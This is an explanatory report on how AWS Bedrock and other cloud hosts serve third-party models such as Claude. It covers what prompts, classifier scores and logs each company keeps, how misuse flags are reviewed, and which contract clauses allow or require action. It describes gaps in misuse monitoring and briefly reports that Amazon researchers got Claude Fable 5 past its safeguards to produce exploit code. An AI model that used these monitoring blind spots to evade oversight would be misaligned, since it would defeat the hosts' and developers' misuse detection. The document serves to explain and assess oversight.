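# How cloud platforms detect and act on misuse of other companies' AI models

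## How cloud platforms sell and run other companies' models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power over the internet, and all three also sell access to AI models that other companies trained. A bank that wants to use Claude, the family of models from the AI company Anthropic, can open an account with Anthropic. If the bank already hosts its website with Amazon, it can also use Claude through its Amazon account and pay for both on one bill. Amazon sells models through Amazon Bedrock, part of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google sells them through its Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, and Microsoft through Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry.

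Selling models this way spreads the evidence of misuse across several companies. If a criminal uses Claude on Bedrock to write malware, Anthropic probably knows most about how people abuse Claude, but it may never receive the conversation. Amazon's computers handle the conversation, but Amazon may not keep a copy. The account may belong to a third company that doesn't know the criminal is one of its users.

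### One request, from the end user to the model and back

In a hypothetical example, a firm sells pharmacies a reference program that uses an Anthropic model through AWS, and a pharmacist asks it about the lethal dose of a heart drug. The pharmacist is the end user. The firm is the customer, because the request goes out under its AWS account. Amazon is the host, the cloud company through whose platform the customer uses the model. Anthropic is the developer, because it trained the model.

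The firm's software adds instructions to the question, such as to answer briefly and name a source. The combined text is called the prompt. The software sends the prompt to Bedrock with a credential that identifies the firm's account. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists two addresses for such requests in each region, both leading to the same engine for running models. AWS checks the credential and passes the prompt to machines that hold a copy of Claude. Claude generates an answer, called the output, and AWS returns it to the firm's software, which displays it to the pharmacist.

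Prompts sent to Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock do not pass through Anthropic. AWS runs each developer's models in a separate internal account that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Prompts are encrypted on their way to the engine that runs the model, and nobody at AWS, the customer or the developer can read them there, according to HKU SPACE's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a repost of an AWS article. This is the usual arrangement. AWS has also assured customers that Bedrock stores no prompts or outputs, but that is no longer true of some of the newest models.

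AWS does not learn who the pharmacist is either, unless the firm's software includes a name in the request. The request comes from the firm's account, and otherwise only the firm can match it to a person.

### Three ways to divide the work

The route changes with the product, even within one cloud. AWS alone offers three arrangements.

| | Claude on Bedrock | Qwen or Kimi on Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
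|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Alibaba Cloud (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Anthropic |
| Seller | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic, through AWS's marketplace |
| Runs the model | AWS | AWS | Anthropic |
| Sends the bill | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Processes prompts and outputs | AWS | AWS | Anthropic |

Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock mostly in the sense that customers accept its commercial terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces a version of those terms from August 2025. AWS still issues the invoice, according to a copy of the AWS Service Terms on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Customers therefore owe duties to Anthropic even though it does not handle their data.

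Qwen and Kimi are open-weight models, which means their Chinese developers have published the trained models for anyone to download. AWS runs its own copies and sells access to customers, who agree to the developer's licence. AWS added Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Coder Next to its Bedrock platform on 10 February 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). A developer's involvement can end once it publishes a model, so Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi, may not know that a given AWS customer exists.

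Claude Platform on AWS is newer, having launched on 11 May (AWS, 2026). The customer signs in with AWS credentials and pays AWS, but the request goes to computers that Anthropic manages. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, signing up creates an organisation in Anthropic's systems, and the form asks for the organisation's name, type, country and intended use. AWS tells customers that Anthropic will process their data outside AWS, and recommends Bedrock to those who need their data to stay within AWS.

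So customers can't reliably tell who can read a conversation from which company bills them, and this is also true on other platforms. Google's customers can choose between a Claude service managed by Google and one managed by Anthropic, while Anthropic is the data processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, in a version that covers models from November 2026.

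### Three kinds of record

AWS offers customers a log that records account details, usage counts and text from model requests. The log is off by default, and its entries go to the customer's own storage. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* includes the account number, the identity that made the call, the number of tokens (word fragments) sent and received, and fields for the request and response.

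Account and payment details show a company who its customers are. They can reveal a customer in a country that the developer does not serve, or ten supposedly separate accounts that share a payment card, but they do not show what anyone asked the model.

Usage counts cover which identity called which model, when, and how much text went in and out. They are most useful for detecting theft. If an account that normally makes a few hundred requests a day makes 50,000 overnight, someone else may well have taken it over. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes how thieves in such cases sell access to the models while the account's owner gets the bill. AWS's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, searches activity records for suspicious calls to Bedrock and reports which identity made them, according to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*. But usage counts cannot distinguish a pharmacist from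 someone planning a poisoning, since each may send one short question.

Detecting misuse requires access to the text of prompts and outputs. Even with the text, a single request may not reveal misuse. An attacker might ask for a program that lists the machines on a network, then for one that tests passwords, then for help compressing a large folder, but an ordinary system administrator might ask for each of these too. Anthropic says it wants traffic from its most capable models stored for a period because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. This text is also the data customers least want anyone to keep, because it can contain patient notes, unreleased source code or legal advice.

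Any of these records can yield an abuse signal (information that suggests misuse). A developer may receive one kind of record without the others. AWS's terms allow it to give the French developer Mistral account and usage information, but not the customer's content. The Canadian developer Cohere tells customers that it receives usage data, such as volume, from the host.

### From an automatic score to a human decision

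Large platforms handle too much traffic for staff to read it all, so software screens it first. A program called a classifier scores a prompt or output for signs of prohibited use. The 2024 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers as assigning a type of harm and a level of confidence. The operator typically picks a threshold, and a score above it flags the request as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also raises more false alarms.

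A usage policy is the list of uses that a host or developer forbids in its contract. Claude on Bedrock has two usage policies, one from AWS and one from Anthropic.

The fastest response to a flag is to block the request, so the customer's software gets an error message instead of an answer. Bedrock may do this when it detects an image that appears to show child sexual abuse, according to the 2026 text of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS may then store the image, review it and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Blocking differs from a refusal, in which the model itself declines to help because its developer trained it to. A refusal is an output like any other, and it need not alert anyone. AWS treats the model's training and the platform's checks as separate layers.

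Blocking software has to decide while the user waits. Later analysis can take hours, use slower programs and compare many requests from one account, but it depends on retention, meaning that the host keeps prompts and outputs for a set time. How much the host keeps matters as much as how long. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except the open-weight ones, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for the same period, with a temporary exemption for some customers. If a host keeps only flagged traffic, later analysis can't find anything the classifier missed.

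Anthropic applies extra rules to some Claude models because of their abilities, and calls them Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has required since 9 June 2026 that these models' prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them, though it now makes exceptions for approved customers.

The opposite arrangement is zero data retention, under which a company stores neither the prompt nor the output after serving the request. On Bedrock a customer can choose this as a setting, and AWS then rejects the customer's requests to any model that requires storage, according to AWS's *Data retention*. On the services that Anthropic runs, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, and it may keep their flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. Its general limit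 for the scores on flagged chats is seven years. These customers can therefore still generate an abuse signal, but if Anthropic keeps only the score, nobody can later check whether the classifier was right.

In human review, a person reads stored prompts and outputs to decide whether misuse occurred. Many systems work without it. For example, *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes the monitoring of one group of AWS's own models as fully automated. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, however, Anthropic requires customers to accept the possibility of human review as a condition of access, and on Bedrock the reviewers work for AWS. AWS may also email a customer to ask for an explanation of its use, and may suspend access if the customer doesn't reply.

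### Why a flag needs investigating

Flags need a lot of follow-up because, when dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. In an invented example, a platform handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 20 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it therefore flags 18 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones.

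- Dangerous requests flagged: 90% of 20, or 18.
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.1% of 999,980, or about 1,000.
- Share of flags that are real: 18 out of about 1,018, or 1.8%.

More than 98 of every 100 flags fall on people like the pharmacist, and the classifier missed two of the 20 dangerous requests. Catching all 20 would raise the share of flags that are correct to only about 2%. Harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 50,000 to 1, so that share depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. For half the flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.002%.

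Suspending every flagged account would therefore punish mostly innocent customers. Reading every flagged conversation is possible but takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes each, 1,018 flags take about 85 hours, or a full day's work for ten or eleven people. A second, slower program can filter the flags first. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and throws out 95% of the false alarms, about 66 flags remain, and about 16 of them, close to one in four, are real. These figures hold only if the second program makes different mistakes from the first, but two programs trained on similar examples may well both wrongly flag the same pharmacist.

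Account records also help reviewers recognize false alarms, which cluster in certain accounts. If the million requests came evenly from 10,000 customers and false alarms fell at random, each customer would have one about every ten days, and five in a day from one account would happen very rarely. But the pharmacy firm might set off the classifier every morning, as might a company that tests other companies' security with their permission. A reviewer who knows what the customer does can clear such an account in minutes, which is hard to do from a score alone.

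The host, the developer and the customer each hold part of what such a reviewer needs. Five questions establish who could have noticed a given case of misuse and who could have stopped it:

1. What does each company record? It may be account details, usage counts, text or some mixture, and the text may last for seconds or for years.
2. Who examines the records? A classifier may be the only reader, and where people read too, they may work for the host or for the developer.
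3. Whom do the examiners tell? A host that finds misuse of Claude might inform Anthropic, the customer, the police or nobody.
4. Who can cut off access? On Bedrock the terms give both AWS and Anthropic a right to suspend a customer, although AWS runs the service.
5. What obliges any of them to act? A contract that says a company "may" investigate or suspend leaves it free to do neither.

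## What Amazon Bedrock sees by default, and what its contracts allow

For most models on Bedrock, AWS can check a conversation for misuse while the model answers, but it keeps no copy to read later. The model's developer does not get the conversation. AWS's terms give it wide permission to investigate customers, suspend them and report their usage to developers, but require it to do very little of this.

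### Scores without text

A developer that wants its model on Bedrock uploads it to an escrow account, a holding area inside AWS where Bedrock can call it. The escrow account has no permission to access Bedrock, and developers cannot see Bedrock's logs, according to AWS documentation quoted in *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, a 2024 exchange on AWS's support forum. So Anthropic cannot look up what a Bedrock customer asked Claude, even if it already suspects that customer of misuse.

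Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, a security analyst's criticism of a later change, says this separation is why regulated companies and European organisations bought models through AWS instead of directly from the developer.

Customers can set how much retention they permit, and each model has a required minimum. Claude Opus 4.8, which is not a Covered Model, requires no retention, so AWS keeps none of its prompts and outputs, whatever the customer's setting, according to the 23 November 2026 version of AWS's data retention page. If a customer permitted human review in order to use Claude Fable 5 and also sent requests to Opus 4.8 from the same project, AWS would keep only the Fable 5 conversations. AWS also says that most models currently need no human review and that it will not review content sent to those models.

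AWS can still run classifiers on that content. In 2024 it described a process in which a classifier scored each prompt and output, and AWS then used these "classifier metrics" to look for possible violations and recurring behaviour. The second step needs only the scores. AWS could, for example, know that 12 of an account's requests on a Tuesday were marked with high confidence as incitement to violence, without having the text of any of them.

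Scores alone are weak evidence of misuse. AWS has warned public-sector customers that safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from a legitimate need, and gave the example of police analysts who read threatening messages as part of their job. This probably explains why AWS usually emails the customer next to ask about their use, as it no longer has the text and has few other ways to find out.

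The public documents also leave it unclear whether a classifier runs on any particular model. In 2024 AWS wrote that it "may" run classifiers on other companies' models, the AWS Security Blog uses "might", and the abuse-detection page of 4 November 2026 uses "may" again. AWS does state outright that Bedrock looks for images of child sexual abuse. The abuse-detection page doesn't give the threshold for a flag or how long AWS keeps the scores.

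### What can reach the developer

In 2024 AWS told customers that it might compile anonymised classifier metrics and share them with developers, according to a copy of Bedrock's abuse-detection page on an unrelated website. The copied wording is probably genuine, because an official AWS page for another service still had nearly the same sentence in April 2026, though it named no recipient. That service runs models built on Amazon's own Nova family. By November 2026 the Bedrock page no longer mentioned metrics.

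AWS did not define the metrics. They might have been totals, such as the share of requests to Claude in a given month that scored high for violence. Anthropic could learn from such totals that attempts at misuse had doubled after a new release and train the next model accordingly, but it could not identify the customer responsible.

AWS's contract gives it a broader permission. Clause 50.12.5 of the *Service Terms* (AWS, 2026), updated on 11 May, lets AWS tell a model's provider about a customer's use of that model, as long as the information does not include the customer's content. The clause does not require AWS to make the information anonymous. AWS may therefore tell Anthropic which account used Claude, when and how much, but it may not use this clause to pass on prompts or outputs.

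Classifier scores fall in between. Suppose AWS told Anthropic that a named account had 60 high-confidence flags for weapons. The message would reveal something about what the customer had written without quoting it. The clause's literal wording seems to allow AWS to send such a message.

A later clause makes that reading less certain. Some Anthropic products, such as its programming tool Claude Code, add metadata to their requests. In the version of its terms dated 15 June 2026, recorded by ConductAtlas, AWS added clause 50.12.5.1, which lets it tell Anthropic which of this metadata a request contains. The stated purpose is to attribute usage to Anthropic's products, which is unrelated to abuse. But AWS would hardly have needed a separate clause if its lawyers had thought the general permission covered facts taken from inside a prompt.

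### How the terms changed in 2026

AWS rewrote its abuse detection clause, 50.12.2, three times between late May and early September. The table also includes the June addition on metadata.

| Version | Detection, storage and review | Information for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | AWS may use automated detection | Link to details of "related information sharing with third parties" |
| 1 June | AWS may store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations | Those words removed from the link |
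| 9 June | AWS stores text only for models it lists, and may review text after detecting a possible violation | Some Claude models require consent to send text to Anthropic |
| 15 June | No change | AWS may report metadata from Anthropic's products |
| 1 September | No change | Clause on sending text to Anthropic removed |

The 1 June version of the terms, which ConductAtlas (2026) compared with the previous one, was the broadest. It let AWS store conversations without limiting this to particular models, so as written it covered every conversation on Bedrock. ConductAtlas recorded that on 9 June AWS limited this power to models named on its abuse-detection page. AWS has since told customers that nothing changed for models released before Claude Fable 5, so it probably did not use the broader power on older Claude models during those eight days.

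AWS could tell developers as much after 1 June as before, even though the words about information sharing had been removed. Its permission to share came from clause 50.12.5, which was still unchanged on 15 June. The removed words were part of a link to a documentation page, so the terms no longer directed customers to an explanation there.

The 9 June wording allows AWS to do more than it currently does. The list of models whose text AWS stores is in the documentation, so AWS can add a model without amending the contract. The sentence on review is also not expressly limited to listed models. This currently makes no practical difference for Opus 4.8, because AWS has no stored text to review.

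These rules also affect some people who have never used Bedrock directly, because several other AWS products run on it and the terms allow its abuse detection to cover those products. According to ConductAtlas, on 1 September AWS added a warning for users of Kiro, its programming assistant, that AWS retains prompts and outputs sent to certain models and that people may review them.

AWS has since issued versions of the terms dated 11 September and 13 October. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms*, a running history of them, lists no change to abuse detection in either version. The site last checked the terms successfully on 21 October.

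### What Anthropic's own terms add

Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock (AWS's copy is dated 18 August 2025) require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use Claude. Customers must also tell Anthropic promptly if they believe someone has compromised their account.

That second duty matches how AWS divides security work. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in the Bedrock service itself, while customers choose the protections for their own accounts. Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, with no exception for activity by a thief.

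Anthropic may suspend a customer without advance warning if it reasonably believes that the customer, or one of the customer's end users, is breaking its usage policy. It must still make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. To end the contract over a breach, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach.

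Anthropic would struggle to form that reasonable belief about a Bedrock customer, because it sees none of the conversations. It might have usage information from AWS, a tip from the police or a security researcher, or evidence that the same company misused Claude on Anthropic's own service. Without information like this, it wouldn't know which customer to question.

The main terms also do not require a customer to report an end user who misuses Claude. Cohere's terms for cloud marketplaces, dated 23 July 2025 and also reproduced by AWS, are stricter. They require the customer to notify Cohere immediately of any breach by a user and to follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting that user off. If the pharmacy software firm used a Cohere model and caught a user planning a poisoning, it would have to tell Cohere, whereas with Claude it could block the user without reporting the incident.

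### Models that AWS sells, and a service that Anthropic runs

AWS adds little more than links to the developers' published licence files for the Qwen and DeepSeek models it sells itself, and a link to Google's terms for Gemma. The marketplace page contains no agreement requiring customers to answer Alibaba's questions or tell DeepSeek about a stolen account.

AWS therefore seems to be the only company with the right to cut off a Bedrock customer who uses Qwen or DeepSeek. Suspension achieves less than it does with Claude, because the customer can download the same model and run it elsewhere, though the largest versions need expensive hardware. The clause on usage information may also apply to these models, because AWS classes them as third-party content, but it is unclear whether "provider" includes a company that only published the model.

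Claude Platform on AWS reverses the usual positions: Anthropic has the conversation, and AWS has only the customer's cloud account.

Clause 50.16.4, which ConductAtlas recorded among the terms that AWS added for this service on 11 May 2026, allows AWS to share information about a customer's use of the service with Anthropic, along with any data needed to run the service. It also allows Anthropic to share account and usage information with AWS. If Anthropic discovered that a customer had used Claude to write malware, it could give AWS the account's details, and AWS could check whether the same account rents servers for the attack. This could be valuable because neither company would see both activities alone. But the clause does not require either company to share information, and the part about what Anthropic may share does not mention the text of conversations.

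### Which clauses say "may" and which say "must"

The table sorts the clauses relevant to misuse into powers ("may") and duties ("must"). Contracts often use "will" instead of "must" for duties, with the same effect.

| Clause | What it covers | May or must | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS 1.3 | Provide information to verify compliance | Must | Customer |
| AWS 1.4 | Notify the customer of content that AWS believes is prohibited | Must | AWS |
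| AWS 1.4 | Disable the content or suspend service if the customer does not act | May | AWS |
| AWS 50.12.1 | Accept the terms that apply to the model | Must | Customer |
| AWS 50.12.2 | Review text after detecting a possible violation | May | AWS |
| AWS 50.12.2 | Use stored text only to detect violations | Must | AWS |
| AWS 50.12.4 | Stay out of a customer's customised model, except to run Bedrock or obey the law | Must | AWS |
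| AWS 50.12.5 | Tell the developer about usage, without content | May | AWS |
| AWS 50.12.6 | Leave watermarks and similar marks of AI origin in place | Must | Customer and end users |
| AWS 50.16.1 | Follow Anthropic's terms on Claude Platform on AWS | Must | Customer |
| AWS 50.16.4 | Share information on Claude Platform on AWS | May | AWS and Anthropic |
| Anthropic D.2 | Answer reasonable questions about identity and use | Must | Customer |
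| Anthropic D.5 | Report a compromised account | Must | Customer |
| Anthropic I.3 | Suspend access | May | Anthropic |
| Anthropic I.3 | Try to give notice of a suspension and restore access | Must | Anthropic |
| Cohere 3(b) | Report a breach by an end user | Must | Customer |
| Cohere 9(b) | Require the host to suspend a customer | May | Cohere |

AWS's separate Responsible AI Policy (2025) follows the same division. Customers must explain their intended uses when AWS asks, and AWS "may investigate and enforce" violations.

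Most of the duties that could reveal misuse therefore fall on the customer, while AWS's duties mainly limit what it does with customers' data. Clause 1.4 comes closest to requiring AWS to act against misuse. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or an important term, it must notify the customer, who then has two business days to remove the content before AWS may disable it. However, AWS can act without prior notice against content that is illegal or threatens its services.

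The clause fits a website or a stored file much better than a question to Claude, because a question leaves nothing to remove. The duty also begins only when AWS believes something is wrong, and none of these clauses requires it to look for problems. The notice goes to the customer, who may be the offender. No clause in the table requires either AWS or Anthropic to warn the other.

There is a reasonable case for this much discretion, since most flags are likely to be false alarms and "may" lets AWS leave the pharmacist alone. But if AWS ignores real misuse, it breaks no promise in these terms to either the developer or a victim.

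### Forty-two flags on one account

In an invented example, a company uses Claude Opus 4.8 to run a study app for chemistry students. The app's 2,000 students send 30,000 requests a week. One student asks 12 questions about making a weapon among his homework questions.

Assume that AWS runs a classifier on this traffic, and that it catches all 12 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else.

- False alarms in the week: 0.1% of 29,988, or about 30.
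- Total flags on the account: about 42.
- False alarms expected from one student who sends 15 requests: 0.015.

If the false alarms fall at random, there will usually be about 20 to 40 a week. AWS would see a slightly busy week on an account that always produces flags. The company could learn far more if it sorted the same flags by student, because a dozen from one student in a week can't be chance. AWS can't do this unless the app's requests identify the students.

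Claude may have refused all 12 questions, but only the student receives the refusals. At most, AWS could keep the account number and, for each flag, the time, type of harm and level of confidence. Even that is uncertain, because the current documentation does not describe how AWS handles scores for such a model. AWS does not keep the text of the exchange, but it would have if the app had used Claude Fable 5.

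AWS would then have to decide whether anyone had broken a rule. Its Responsible AI Policy forbids using AI to harm people, to get around safety filters or to let a weapon kill without human control, but has no general rule about weapons questions. AWS may also check for violations of Anthropic's usage policy. It could email the company to ask what its app is for, or do nothing.

The company would have to answer from its own records, and if it had kept none, nobody could recover what the student asked. A copy of AWS's guidance, titled *Providing developers and data scientists with secure access to generative AI FMs*, recommends that customers turn on the log of prompts and outputs, which neither AWS nor the developer can read. With that log and its own user records, the company could find the 12 questions, identify the student and block him. It might have caught him sooner with its own filter,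 which the AWS Security Blog suggests using to spot problem users early.

Anthropic might hear nothing about these 42 flags. If AWS still shared anonymised totals, the totals would combine them with flags from every other Claude customer on Bedrock. If AWS instead named the account under clause 50.12.5, Anthropic could question the company and suspend it, but neither Anthropic nor AWS could check the company's reply against the conversation.

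Only the company can block the student without cutting off everyone else. AWS could suspend the company's access to Claude or to all of Bedrock, but 1,999 other students would also lose their app. A cautious reviewer would want stronger evidence than a week of slightly higher usage before doing that.

If the company in the example is itself asking about weapons and the study app is a cover story, the warning goes to the culprit, who also writes the explanation. Clause 1.3 lets AWS request more materials, including copies of the customer's software, but AWS would still have no stored conversation to compare with them.

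### The contracts between AWS and the developers

The contracts between AWS and the developers are not public. They might oblige AWS to warn a developer about a suspicious customer, or to suspend the customer when the developer asks. The published documents give some clues.

Cohere gets usage data from hosts, which suggests an agreement to supply it. Cohere also tells customers that it may require the host to suspend a customer who has not fixed a serious breach within 14 days of written notice, or sooner if there is a risk of irreparable harm. Cohere would be very unlikely to write this unless at least one host had agreed to carry out such requests. But its terms cover several cloud marketplaces, so that host may not be AWS.

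Anthropic's terms give it a right to suspend access but don't specify how it would do so on machines that AWS operates. Either AWS must act on Anthropic's request, or AWS has given Anthropic some control over access. Cohere's wording makes the first seem more likely, but this is a guess based on another company's contract.

Developers can attach conditions to the sale of their models. AWS tells customers that some developers require Amazon to carry out human review before they will allow access. Developers also have some say over exceptions. In an October 2026 copy of its data retention page, AWS told customers that Anthropic managed eligibility for zero data retention on Claude. By 23 November, AWS was directing customers to its own account teams, but still said these decisions were made in coordination with the developer.

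None of this establishes a duty to report suspected misuse. The absence of such a duty from the customer's contract is only weak evidence that none exists, because AWS would normally make that promise in its contract with Anthropic. But AWS keeps no text from Opus 4.8, and clause 50.12.5 of the published terms does not let it share content. Even if AWS had promised to report every suspicious user of that model, it could give Anthropic little more than an account name, some usage figures and perhaps a count of flags.

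## How Bedrock came to store and review Claude Fable 5 conversations

On 9 June 2026 AWS began offering Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, but only to customers who agreed to let AWS store their prompts and outputs for 30 days and share them with Anthropic. Three days later AWS withdrew the model at Anthropic's request because of a US government order. It returned on 1 July. By 1 September AWS had changed the condition so that it now keeps the prompts and outputs itself, and its own staff may read any that a classifier flags.

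### The launch on 9 June

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to a small group of approved organisations. Fable 5 has more safeguards. If a prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health looks harmful, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers first had to change their data retention mode to `provider_data_share`. In its launch post, AWS said that Anthropic required human review and 30 days of data retention, and warned customers that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Under the June version of the service terms, part of which ConductAtlas preserved, customers who consented also instructed AWS to transfer their content and associated metadata to Anthropic.

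In a shorter announcement on the same day, however, AWS (2026) told customers that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". Anthropic also tells customers that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. Chris Farris, who wrote Securosis' criticism of the launch, suggested that both accounts could be true if AWS holds the text on its own storage and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. He added that neither company had given a clear answer in writing.

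It is unclear whether Anthropic ever received or read a Bedrock customer's conversation. AWS had permission to send these conversations, and its June documentation stated that it did so. The 23 November version states that AWS does not share content with developers "today", but does not explain whether it did so during the summer.

A separate rule applied when Opus 4.8 answered a prompt sent to Fable 5. According to the June version of AWS's data retention page, AWS neither kept the answer nor shared it with Anthropic. AWS presumably stored the prompt, since it had gone to Fable 5. In that case, an investigator could read the suspicious question but not the answer. The page was inconsistent, however, because a nearby sentence described AWS as retaining data from Opus 4.8.

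### Why AWS withdrew Fable 5

Amazon helped set off the withdrawal. On Thursday 11 June it told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

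The government told Anthropic on Friday afternoon to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down within 90 minutes. At about 5:30 p.m. Eastern time, it sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. AWS then posted a notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Opus 4.8 and other models stayed available.

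This is some evidence that Anthropic can enforce a suspension on machines that AWS runs by asking AWS to cut off access. But the request covered a whole model and followed a government order. AWS might respond differently if Anthropic asked it to cut off one large customer on suspicion of misuse.

Amazon's researchers wrote the prompts in this dispute themselves, so neither Amazon nor Anthropic needed any customer's conversations, and the limits on what AWS may share about its customers did not apply. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't disclose those discussions. Axios does not report whether Amazon warned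 Anthropic before calling the White House.

The finding may also have been less serious than the response suggests. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

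The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July and promised to bring back the cloud versions as quickly as possible. On Bedrock this took less than a day. The Japanese company Classmethod reported in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that it got an answer from Fable 5 that afternoon, Japanese time. The model was listed in five AWS regions, up from two in June.

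Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If human reviewers work from the same flags, stopping Amazon's technique also means that they see more code from innocent customers.

### From sharing with Anthropic to review by AWS

When Fable 5 became available again, the old condition still applied. Classmethod's test relied on the retention setting the company had chosen in June. The replacement setting, `aws_review`, seems to have arrived later in the summer. At the end of July, a copy of AWS's *PutAccountDataRetention*, a technical reference for the setting, still didn't include `aws_review`, but that copy comes from AWS's separate European cloud and may have been out of date.

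The new rule was in place by 1 September, when Fable 5.1 launched. AWS (2026) announced that Anthropic had made the new model a Covered Model. In a fuller launch post, reposted by HKU SPACE, AWS told customers to set `aws_review` and expect human review by Amazon personnel, with nothing shared with Anthropic. AWS probably made the switch in August, but the entries up to 24 August in its change log, *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, mention neither `aws_review` nor the introduction of the retention modes in June.

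AWS also deleted from its service terms the instruction to transfer text to Anthropic, but customers must still opt in. ConductAtlas (2026) describes this opt-in as permission to send content to Anthropic, which contradicts AWS's documentation. The opt-in makes more sense as permission for AWS to keep and review the text.

Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 a Covered Model on 9 November, and the same rule applies to it. AWS's data retention page, in its 23 November version, lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as the models that require `aws_review`. It lists no Mythos model, although the June version put Mythos 5 under the same rule as Fable 5. The page therefore doesn't make clear who reviews Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

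AWS describes the scope of human review in two ways. On its data retention page, it says staff may review "any request" to a Fable model. In the 4 November version of its abuse-detection page, it says programs examine all the stored text and people may review traffic that a classifier has flagged. The narrower description is probably closer to normal practice, and it fits the service terms, in which AWS mentions review after it detects a possible violation. But a customer who sets `aws_review` has accepted that staff may review any request.

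### How the settings decide whether Bedrock answers

Bedrock compares what the customer permits with what the model requires. The retention modes run from least to most permissive:

- `none`: AWS stores nothing.
- `default`: AWS follows the model's own retention policy and may keep text to detect abuse, but the developer does not receive it.
- `aws_review`: AWS may also have its staff read the text, if the model requires human review.
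- `provider_data_share`: the customer also permits sharing with the developer, but AWS no longer uses this permission.

Each model has a list, `allowed_modes`, of the modes it accepts. If the customer's mode is not on the list, Bedrock returns an error and does not send the prompt to the model. In June, Fable 5 accepted only `provider_data_share`. It and its successors now also accept `aws_review`. Opus 4.8 accepts all four modes.

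The table shows the result under the rules of 23 November.

| Customer's mode | Opus 4.8 | A model that requires storage but no human review | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | Answers; AWS keeps nothing | Refused | Refused |
| `default` | Answers; AWS keeps nothing | Answers; AWS may keep text | Refused |
| `aws_review` | Answers; AWS keeps nothing | Answers; AWS may keep text | Answers; AWS keeps text and may read it |
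| `provider_data_share` | Answers; AWS keeps nothing | Answers; AWS may keep text | Answers; AWS keeps text and may read it |

A more permissive mode therefore gives access to more models without changing how AWS treats the others.

The customer can set a mode for its whole account or for a single project, and the project's setting takes priority. Setting either to `inherit` passes the choice to the next level up. Suppose a hospital sets its account to `none` and a research project to `aws_review`. Researchers can use Fable 5.2 from that project. The billing team's project is set to `inherit`, so the account's `none` applies and Bedrock refuses the project's requests to Fable. If the account were also set to `inherit`, the model's own default would apply.

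An account's setting applies only in the AWS region where the customer made it. In Classmethod's July test, a request to Fable 5 from the US worked, but one from Tokyo failed with a message that the mode "default" was not available. Classmethod could not identify the cause, but it may have chosen the sharing mode in the US region and never set one in Tokyo.

Customers also can't always limit review to a single project, because projects exist on only one of Bedrock's two addresses for requests. On 15 August, AWS began recommending the other address for new applications. A customer who follows that advice has to permit review for the whole account in a region. This doesn't affect other models' text, but the customer then needs separate controls or a second account to stop the billing team from using Fable.

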